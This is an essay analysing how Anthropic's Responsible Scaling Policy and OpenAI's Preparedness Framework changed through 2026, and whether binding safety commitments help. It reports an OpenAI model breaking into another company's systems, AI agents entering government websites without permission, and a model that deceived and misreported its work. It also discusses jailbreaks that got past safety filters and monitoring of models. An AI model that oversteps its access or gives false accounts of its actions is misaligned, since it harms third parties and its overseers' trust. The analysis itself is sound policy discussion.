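Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy several times, according to its public log (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.0 came out in October 2024. In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also separated the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research work from the one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. Version 2.2 made a small change to the security standard in May 2025, and version 3.0 replaced the whole policy in February 2026.

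Until then, the policy implied that if a model crossed a threshold before Anthropic's safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause or slow development and release until they were.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this worked inside Anthropic. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work mainly on its own version. He had hoped the policies would act as a forcing function, a public goal whose main effect is to make an organisation finish work it would otherwise put off. A company that has said training a model without certain protections is unsafe will be embarrassed if it doesn't have them. He also hoped that regulators would copy practices companies had already tried, and that people would come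 to agree more about the risks. He says a long voluntary pause was never a core goal.

METR's original proposal therefore suggested an escape clause that would let a developer exceed its own limits if it believed that the risks from other developers' progress were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic left itself more room. It could revise its policy at any time, and it had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Many people still thought the company had bound itself to the mast, as Karnofsky puts it, and he accepts that Anthropic gave them that impression.

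Karnofsky now thinks METR overestimated how much tests would reveal. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects developers to stay in it for a long time. METR's exit clause would be little use to them there. A developer that can't show the risk is low has to pause, and it can't use the clause without announcing that the risk is unacceptably high, which it can't honestly do.

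### How the binding form could do harm

One of Karnofsky's complaints is that the security standard concentrated effort on a few prominent measures. Anthropic worked especially hard on limiting how fast data can leave its computers. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the company lets out no more than one megabyte a second, a thief would need nearly 12 days to copy them, which gives the company time to notice. Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, and that the policy also led Anthropic to build up its security staff and skills faster. But he worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. The students who were told to fix a paragraph's grammar similarly missed the errors in its content.

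Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that version even without the data limits. On either reading, the data limits, one of the company's largest security projects, may have made little difference to whether it met its own standard.

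Karnofsky's most serious complaint concerns the levels above ASL-3. People understood the policy to mean that once models reached the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have to protect their weights even from attackers backed by governments. The company's leaders thought models might well get there within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to build such protection that fast without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it to much the same effect. He cites a RAND study that concluded that nobody can currently achieve the highest level of security, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

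A goal that distant did not motivate staff as ASL-3 had. They could pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement never took effect. In Barro and Gordon's model, a central bank likewise achieves more with a looser promise that people can believe.

Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to judge that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but the incentive to reach those conclusions can affect honest people too. Suppose a model that crosses a threshold unnoticed would do 100 units of harm, all of which a timely response would prevent. If the response is to add safeguards that do 5 units of harm themselves, the company should declare the threshold crossed whenever it thinks the chance that the model has crossed it is above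 5%. If the response is a long pause that does 60 units of harm, the company does better to wait until the chance is above 60%. Evidence pointing to a 30% chance would therefore lead the company to declare the threshold crossed if it only had to add safeguards, but not if it had to pause.

Neither decision is a mistake by the company's own reckoning, but the result can mislead outsiders. They will take "below the threshold" as a finding about the model, when it partly reflects what the company would lose by pausing.

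Karnofsky also warns that people who think a safeguard is unreasonable will try to satisfy the letter of the rule and lose sight of its purpose. Researchers call this "goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Karnofsky presents this more as a risk than as something he saw at Anthropic. He also fears that burdensome rules with small benefits will turn people against safety work in general.

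### Was the pause a flaw or the purpose?

Much of this case depends on whether Anthropic should ever pause alone. Karnofsky thinks that a unilateral pause would achieve little now, because some rivals not far behind would treat it as an opportunity. He doesn't rule out a future pause but doesn't want the company to commit to one in advance. If he is right, a security standard that Anthropic can't meet is a bad rule, since it would halt the company for no good reason.

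People who think a company should not build a model it can't protect will see the same standard differently. To them, the rule exists for exactly the case where the protection isn't ready, and if nobody can build that protection yet, that is a reason to stop. Karnofsky agrees with critics that vague policies are worrying because they give companies more room to justify what they already want. But he argues that the field changes too quickly for anyone to write good rigid rules, so a company may end up tied to measures that don't help.

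It is also doubtful that circumstances changed. Karnofsky writes that he already believed in 2023 that state-proof security would be out of reach if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway because he thought companies would push back on anything impossible and would "figure something out" if regulation never came. He also says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. A state that pleaded changed circumstances on these grounds under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention would probably fail, because it had foreseen the problem. He did learn how hard it is to prove that a risk is either low or high, and how reluctant people would be to let a company revise its policy. The first is a real discovery about the world, and it weakens any rule that relies on a clear line between safe and dangerous models.

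### Resistance to jailbreaks

Karnofsky also describes a rule that worked. ASL-3 required Anthropic to make its models hard to jailbreak on chemical and biological weapons, meaning hard to trick with prompts into giving help they are supposed to refuse. Karnofsky believes the company would never have got as far as it did without a very similar policy.

Much of the difficulty was getting busy people to cooperate. Researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Other teams had to build them into Anthropic's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update them as the products changed. The filters sometimes blocked harmless requests, so someone had to deal with annoyed customers and decide who deserved an exemption. Outside companies that offered Anthropic's models had to run the same filters. Any of these teams might have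 had other priorities, but because Anthropic had publicly declared the goal and a senior officer was responsible for it, a team that got in the way had to justify itself.

Karnofsky is unsure the result was worth the effort, since Anthropic might have done better with weaker protection across more subjects. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy. But his example is specific, and it is more believable because it counts against his general complaint.

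Putting his judgements side by side shows how far the effect depended on the goal:

| Goal | Could Anthropic reach it? | What followed, in Karnofsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| Resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons | Yes, with great effort | Protection that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved |
| ASL-3 security, on the looser reading | Yes, fairly easily | Some useful investment, perhaps at the expense of ordinary security |
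| ASL-3 security, including against skilled insiders | Not in the time available | Confusion about what staff were aiming for |
| Security against state-backed attackers | Not without a pause or something close to it | Little urgency, and pressure on risk assessments |

He concludes that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious, achievable and very likely to be worth achieving. This is good advice for getting work done, but what a company can achieve depends on what it is willing to give up. A developer that has decided not to slow down can achieve fewer safeguards, and if it sets only achievable goals, its policy will never require it to stop.

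A less binding commitment, to explain changes publicly, also seems to have helped. When Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections, it published a report explaining why it thought they met the standard. Since then, when someone has proposed changing a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. Staff could still make the change if they had a reason they were willing to publish.

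### What Anthropic did when its rules fitted badly

If binding rules preserve outdated measures, the policy's history should contain measures that Anthropic kept after they had stopped being useful. The best-documented early cases are in a review that Anthropic published in October 2024, after a year under the first version. It listed four ways in which the company had fallen short of the letter of its policy:

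- It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra time had let staff draw out the models' abilities more fully, which made the tests better.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing how well models work on their own. It thought the new test measured the same ability better, but the old wording could be read as requiring a change to the policy first.
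- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.
- Tests in one area were not designed to provide the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned, which was meant to allow for a model's growth between tests. Anthropic said that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence.

Anthropic judged that all four issues posed minimal risk. The deadline and the placeholder tasks fit Karnofsky's argument, because following the rules strictly would have produced worse tests. The company did not know how to meet the safety margin requirement. The missing techniques were an ordinary lapse that a better-written rule would not have excused.

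The rule did not hold Anthropic to a worse course for long in any of these cases. Staff overran the deadline and used the better test, and the company then changed the policy. It doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, although the overrun had been only three days. A longer interval gives staff time to avoid rushed tests that miss dangerous abilities, but it also means that tests may come too late to catch them. Under the simple formula for how often to review a plan, doubling the interval makes sense if each review takes four times as much work or the world changes a quarter as fast. AI was not developing more slowly in 2024, so if three months had been about right, the longer interval is hard to justify unless thorough tests took far more work than Anthropic had expected.

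The May 2025 revision made a smaller change to the text. The ASL-3 security standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. In version 2.2, Anthropic rewrote a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders in general as well as state-compromised ones. This settled the disagreement among staff in favour of the weaker requirement, in the same month that the company first applied the standard.

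A supporter of the change can say that Anthropic removed a requirement it could not have met and openly recorded the change in its public log. A critic can reply that if a company relaxes a standard just as it takes effect, the standard did little to constrain it. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither describes an agent stuck with an outdated rule.

Evidence from the following months supports Karnofsky more strongly. He had been pushing for the full revision for about a year before Anthropic made it, and he says the old policy was distorting the company's work every day in the meantime. He blames the delay partly on people who treated any loosening as dishonourable, whatever the reasons for it, which is the usual problem with commitments that rest on reputation. But a year is not obviously too long to reconsider a company's main safety policy, and some of his colleagues may have thought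 the old rules were worth keeping.

The commitments that stayed in place that year mainly set out possible future requirements. Anthropic never had to pause under the higher levels or build the security they called for. These requirements could still do harm by influencing the company's plans and risk assessments, as Karnofsky says they did, but that is different from keeping a safeguard that no longer serves its purpose.

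Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic published something close to independent support for his remark about risk assessment. It announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that this was increasingly hard to rule out and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised such reports for all models clearly more capable than an earlier one. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar analysis, so the report made the doubtful judgement matter less. Anthropic was able to do this under the old policy.

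This suggests that the judgements were difficult, but not that anyone felt pressure to make them in one direction. The evidence for that pressure, and for the claim that ordinary security suffered, is mostly Karnofsky's word. He was well placed to know, and he is criticising a scheme he helped to invent. But he also led the work on its replacement, which gives him a reason to remember the old policy's faults. Minutes like the Federal Reserve's would be much stronger evidence.

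### OpenAI's unfinished rule

A second case is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which was tested in public. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, at which a model needs strong safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it needs them even during development. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

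OpenAI described what High safeguards might look like, but a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that even these descriptions were very vague and that it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI had not yet set a standard for Critical models. It promised to "halt further development" until it had specified one, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

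This version loosened OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported, but now allowed the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards. Two months later, in June 2025, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. The old limit might not have stopped their release, because it applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. But here too, a company revised a restriction shortly before it might have started to matter.

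The 2025 text also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

### The pauses of August 2026

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during testing. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that a different model, Astra, had done so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet new security requirements and let the rest continue.

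Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also introduced monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company concluded that Astra was indeed Critical, but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. It had restarted the large run on 28 August. The model went on sale as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

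Some press reports treated all this as the framework in action. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as something the framework required, and Fortune (2026) explained that OpenAI had committed itself to pausing at the Critical threshold. Comparing each step with the 2025 text gives a more mixed picture:

| What OpenAI did | What the 2025 framework required | Duty or fresh decision? |
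|---|---|---|
| Stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the break-in | A review of safeguards that seem not to be working | Fresh decision |
| Paused Astra work that fell below the new security requirements | Extra safeguards during development for a model at or forecast to reach Critical | Duty, though OpenAI chose the requirements |
| Held back its largest training run until 28 August | The same | Partly a duty; OpenAI also wanted more evidence about the model's behaviour |
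| Delayed Astra's release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Duty |
| Paused its most advanced training again in September | A review of safeguards that seem not to be working | Fresh decision |
| Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Safeguards against severe harm, including harm from a model acting on its own | Mostly a fresh decision |

Reporters linked the two-week stop to the framework more often than any other step, but OpenAI tied it to the break-in. According to Fortune, the company said at a briefing that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident alone, though the incident had made the work more urgent. The 2025 text did not require a pause in training when a model misbehaved.

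Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is harder to establish. Read literally, the promise may never have required a halt. The duty begins when a model reaches the Critical level and ends when OpenAI has specified suitable standards, and the company had new security requirements in force by the time it formally placed Astra at that level on 1 September. A stricter reader would argue that a developer who can't rule out the Critical level should act as if the model had reached it. On that view, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August and resumed only when it had settled on a standard. It stopped only part of the work, and it was still drawing up some of its new requirements over the following weeks. Under the framework, an internal group of senior staff advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and how to respond, and the company's leaders make the final decision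 on its recommendations. OpenAI therefore had considerable control over when its own duty began.

OpenAI announced an awkward result within a day of reaching it and delayed its own product, rather than using that control to avoid the issue. This is the opposite of what Karnofsky's account of pressure would predict. OpenAI may have been able to do this because the consequences were mild. It could end a halt by specifying standards, which took weeks, whereas Anthropic feared that its higher security levels would take years. In the earlier example's terms, declaring the threshold crossed was closer to a response that costs 5 than to a pause that costs 60. After the recent break-in, silence would also have looked much worse if anyone had found out later.

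Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading AI company would unilaterally pause or slow development by a significant amount because of a policy like this. Six months later OpenAI did slow down, partly because of one. His prediction holds only if a few weeks don't count as significant, or if the policy had little influence on the decision. There is some support for the second reading, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the slowdown by citing a general promise to act if the company felt that models' abilities were advancing faster than safety work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes him and notes that the companies seemed to have swapped roles. Anthropic, which had by then given up its implied pause, said it didn't need to stop work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

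### The model OpenAI withheld

In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. On 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company needed to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

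Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and describing its work to users. That bar is not in the 2025 framework, which covers severe harm, defined by OpenAI as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework does require safeguards against a dangerous model acting on its own, so a badly behaved successor to Astra might have failed that requirement too. But a model can be too unreliable to sell without threatening harm on that scale, and Jain attributed the decision to the model's behaviour, not to a capability threshold.

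OpenAI therefore withheld a model although no specific rule required it to, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company with discretion can still hold back. But the circumstances favoured caution. OpenAI had just been through several embarrassing incidents, its president was due at the White House with other AI executives the next day, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slower pace. A company with discretion may not hold back without such scrutiny. It is also hard to say what OpenAI would have done if it had never adopted a framework, since years of testing models against thresholds had given it staff and procedures for detecting such problems.

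### Too few rules, not too many

On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dates from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that were only hypothetical when it was written. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The company had expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

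OpenAI lacked some useful safeguards, but the framework's age had not forced it to keep useless ones. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke out because it had underestimated what that model could do. It had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses that it considered most dangerous. This resembles Godwin's worry about attention, since a company that has decided where the danger lies may stop looking elsewhere. But the framework didn't forbid wider monitoring, and a company with no framework could have made the same misjudgement.

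OpenAI has since proposed a different kind of rule. On the day it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run. It hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence of the sort regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants. The company was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

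Such a requirement would apply to every large run, so a company would gain less by judging that a model was just below a threshold. Someone would still have to decide whether the documentation was good enough, and a company eager to continue would have a motive to think it was.

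## What is lost and gained when AI developers make their commitments easier to change?

OpenAI was still drafting its new rules in the autumn of 2026, but Anthropic had been working under looser rules since February. Many of Anthropic's critics had taken its old policy as a promise. In November Anthropic slowed down, although its policy did not require it to.

### What replaced the implied pause

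Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. The company's stated reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it was responding to a change in circumstances that it expected.

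The new policy has five main parts, and they bind the company to different degrees.

| Part | What Anthropic undertakes | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Its own plans | To keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse, and extend them as models improve | Whatever rivals do |
| Recommendations for the industry | To argue for much stronger safeguards at higher thresholds, including security against most state-backed thieves | Anthropic won't commit to meeting them alone |
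| Frontier Safety Roadmap | To publish safety goals and report whether it meets them | It must keep a roadmap, but it can miss or change the goals |
| Risk Reports | To publish an assessment of overall risk every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use | It must publish them, but it judges the risk itself |
| Commitments about competitors | To delay development in two situations | Only with strong evidence about rivals |

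Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead, meaning that it has built, or is about to build, a model above the highest threshold and has clear evidence that no rival soon will. It cannot continue until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must also delay if all its rivals at that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs, though it can rarely be sure how careful its rivals are. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause. Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this part of the policy signals intentions and was not meant to solve the coordination problem.

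Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which an escape clause let it lower if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Now it starts from a lower standard and will go higher only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the higher standard and is now a reason to stay at the lower one. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic did not weaken any protection it already had in place.

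### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, includes a log of the changes, several of which tightened the company's procedures. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose its directors, the power to request an external review of any Risk Report. The same month, it added that it might pause even when the commitments about competitors did not require it to.

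The most important threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and Anthropic changed its definition in both April and July. In February, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the threshold would be crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or if AI was progressing twice as fast as it would have without much help from AI and automated research was a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, so models that would normally improve 9-fold in a year by some measure would improve 81-fold.

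The July revision also settled a doubtful case. If human researchers alone could now manage only a 3-fold improvement a year, and AI tools brought the total back up to 9-fold, Anthropic would not count that as crossing the threshold. The tools would be making a dramatic difference, but the result might only continue a steady trend. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which it says has been hard to define.

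These changes support both sides of the argument. A company bound to the February wording would have had to keep using a test it no longer thought measured the danger. But outsiders can't easily rely on a threshold whose definition changes twice in five months, especially when one change excludes a case that some people would have counted.

### People who had relied on the old policy

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, gave the most detailed account of this reliance in his comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance and that he should hold it to its thresholds. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka told them that this was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the standard before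 it had to meet it. He says they dismissed this and told him to defer to people with more experience in computer security.

When a critic complained publicly that the policy left it unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. After the policy changed, Hubinger said he had been describing what the conditions were, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka compares this to a website owner who assures a worried user that private messages will never be passed on, then amends the privacy policy and passes them on. The privacy policy had always allowed amendments, but the user had asked what would actually happen.

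In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the reactions, including the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's list of what Anthropic had gained from the impression that its commitments were firmer. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the company and its staff used this impression to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation.

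Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded in reply that the company and many of its staff had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were, that this showed poor judgement, and that he was among those at fault. He also accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation, arguing that the voluntary commitments were supposed to be a trial for future laws, and that it was better to discover that precise thresholds worked badly before legislators adopted them. Karnofsky has said he saw surprisingly few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it.

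Habryka thinks Anthropic's old policy was unworkable, that the company should never have published it, and that it was right to abandon it. But he also thinks people should hold companies accountable for broken promises. In contract law terms, he is asking for damages, not performance. Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before the old rules constrained it, but says people should now treat its commitments as statements of intent.

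Mowshowitz also answers Karnofsky's complaint that people treated any loosening as dishonourable. No law enforced the policy, and Anthropic would not have lost a deposit by breaking it, so other people's anger was the only penalty. Karnofsky says he wants some friction when a company revises its policy, as long as critics focus on whether the changes are good. But outsiders can judge that only if they know roughly what the company knows. Otherwise, disapproving of every loosening may be crude, but it is their only deterrent.

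### Keeping, escaping or dropping the pause

Williams and Freund started out with a negative view of the change and came round to a more positive one. They compare three things Anthropic could have done:

1. It could have kept the commitment and paused whenever its safeguards fell short. It would then have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research.
2. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came. It would then have had a motive to argue that its own models added little to the total risk, even if they added a lot.
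3. It could drop the commitment, explain why, and introduce other measures.

They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. Their argument depends on the prediction that Anthropic would not really have paused, which they already thought likely. Someone who gave the old pledge even a modest chance of working would find the first option more attractive.

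The list also leaves out some intermediate options, two of which Williams and Freund suggest elsewhere in the same article. Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Neither would have forced it to stop while rivals went ahead. Competition therefore explains why Anthropic dropped the pause, but not why it made so few other firm commitments.

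Williams and Freund count the loss of a warning signal as a real drawback. A company that stopped work because it judged the danger too great would attract attention and might prompt governments to act. A report concluding that the risk is unacceptable will have less effect if the company continues its work.

Karnofsky replies that a pause would probably make Anthropic look deluded in the current political climate, and would help its rivals raise money and recruit. He compares the situation to a game in which the leading player can most credibly offer a draw. He has written a private document describing when he thinks a unilateral pause would be right, and says he may publish a version of it, as Habryka has urged him to do. Publishing it would not bind the company, but outsiders could compare it with the company's later decisions.

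### Will other companies loosen their rules too?

Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and many modeled theirs on it. Williams and Freund worry that some will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Mowshowitz expects the change to make others less willing to make sacrifices, and to strengthen people who want to continue regardless of the danger.

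Anthropic's side replies that companies mostly imitate what others do. Karnofsky used to think they would compete over the text of their policies, but now thinks they compete over visible practices, such as the quality of a Risk Report. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

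There is some evidence for both views. OpenAI had given itself permission to match a less careful rival ten months before Anthropic's change, so it did not need Anthropic's example. It still slowed its own work in August 2026. When Anthropic offered outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, OpenAI made a similar commitment. But companies may also copy a practice's limits. Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators all the access this implied, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

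Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard a rival introduces, if it can do so at similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome this. Mowshowitz objects to judging safety by comparison, because being as careful as rivals doesn't protect anyone if none of them is careful enough.

### Who marks the work?

Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will in effect be evaluating itself. It sets the goals in its roadmap, judges its progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. It must get an outside review only if its trustees ask for one, or if a report covers a model above the highest threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader could not assess the conclusions. Anthropic also decides whether a model is above that threshold.

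By April 2026, Anthropic had declared two of the roadmap's goals complete. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which it replaced with more detailed goals for the projects themselves. A harder goal, set in February and due in January 2027, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached this goal in October, three months early.

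The goal was specific, and Anthropic had said in advance how it would test whether the goal was met and that it was only moderately confident of success. But Anthropic made the comparison and judged the result itself. The original goal mentioned filters for both chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison used bug bounties on the biological weapons filters.

Independent testing can correct both a company and its critics. Habryka argued that Anthropic's filters were only a minor obstacle because anyone could get past them in about ten hours. A researcher whose work he had relied on replied that the attack concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's published claim had not covered. The researcher's team later got past the biological filters too, but it took about 40 hours. They reported the weakness, and it was then patched.

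Karnofsky defends the late date for compulsory outside review. He argues that reviewers would see highly sensitive information and could publish opinions that Anthropic could not easily rebut, and that the company had almost no experience of the process. It also wanted reviewers with no financial or personal ties to its staff, and such people are hard to find in a small field. He says that promising a review later pushes the company to practise now, though he concedes that the threshold should ideally be lower.

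Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, raised a different worry. Crossing a fixed threshold can at least alert people to danger. If a company instead reassesses the overall risk every few months, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment that makes people stop.

### Declaring a threshold crossed

In November 2026 Anthropic had to apply its revised threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the decision through the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. In an early version, Anthropic warned that it might imminently meet the threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with uncertainty,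 that this model had not crossed the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the statement to investors concerns the direction of the company's research.

Karnofsky's argument about pressure would predict this. Crossing roughly this threshold now leads to further security work, closer monitoring and possibly an outside review, where it once meant security that could withstand state attackers, or a pause. The company had much less to lose by declaring the threshold crossed, and it did so early.

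Securities law also gave the company a reason to be frank, because hiding a serious risk from people buying its shares can lead to lawsuits and penalties. The law may explain its frankness as much as the new policy does. Outside findings also supported the company's account. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* mentions that METR published findings that month showing Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

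### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced several steps to slow the company down:

- Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the first stage of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full use of one such model by its own staff.
- For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

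In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the six-week delay mainly to secure the company's model weights and improve its alignment work, which aims to make models behave as people intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. According to Global News, the company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

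Anthropic does not appear to have been required to delay. Version 3.4 requires a delay when Anthropic has a clear lead, but Amodei describes American developers as rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure six weeks is a substantial sacrifice, almost half of a three-month lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling the delays costly, and notes that Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. Investors did not obviously object, since the share price was up about 10% on the day of the announcement.

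The episode counts against a prediction Mowshowitz reported in the spring, that Anthropic would do nothing for safety that interfered much with its business. He had promised to admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at a significant cost. It is debatable whether six weeks counts as an extended period.

It is much weaker evidence that discretion works better than a binding rule. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have done in November under the old policy. It might have stopped for years, decided it had not quite reached the threshold, or rewritten the policy. The pressure to slow down was also unusually strong. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described OpenAI researchers signing a petition to pace development, and OpenAI had since withheld a model of its own. A company with discretion may behave differently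 when its rivals are speeding up and there is little outside scrutiny.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has not explained how the company would find this out. The old thresholds were an attempt to decide in advance how it would tell.

### Is fourteen days enough?

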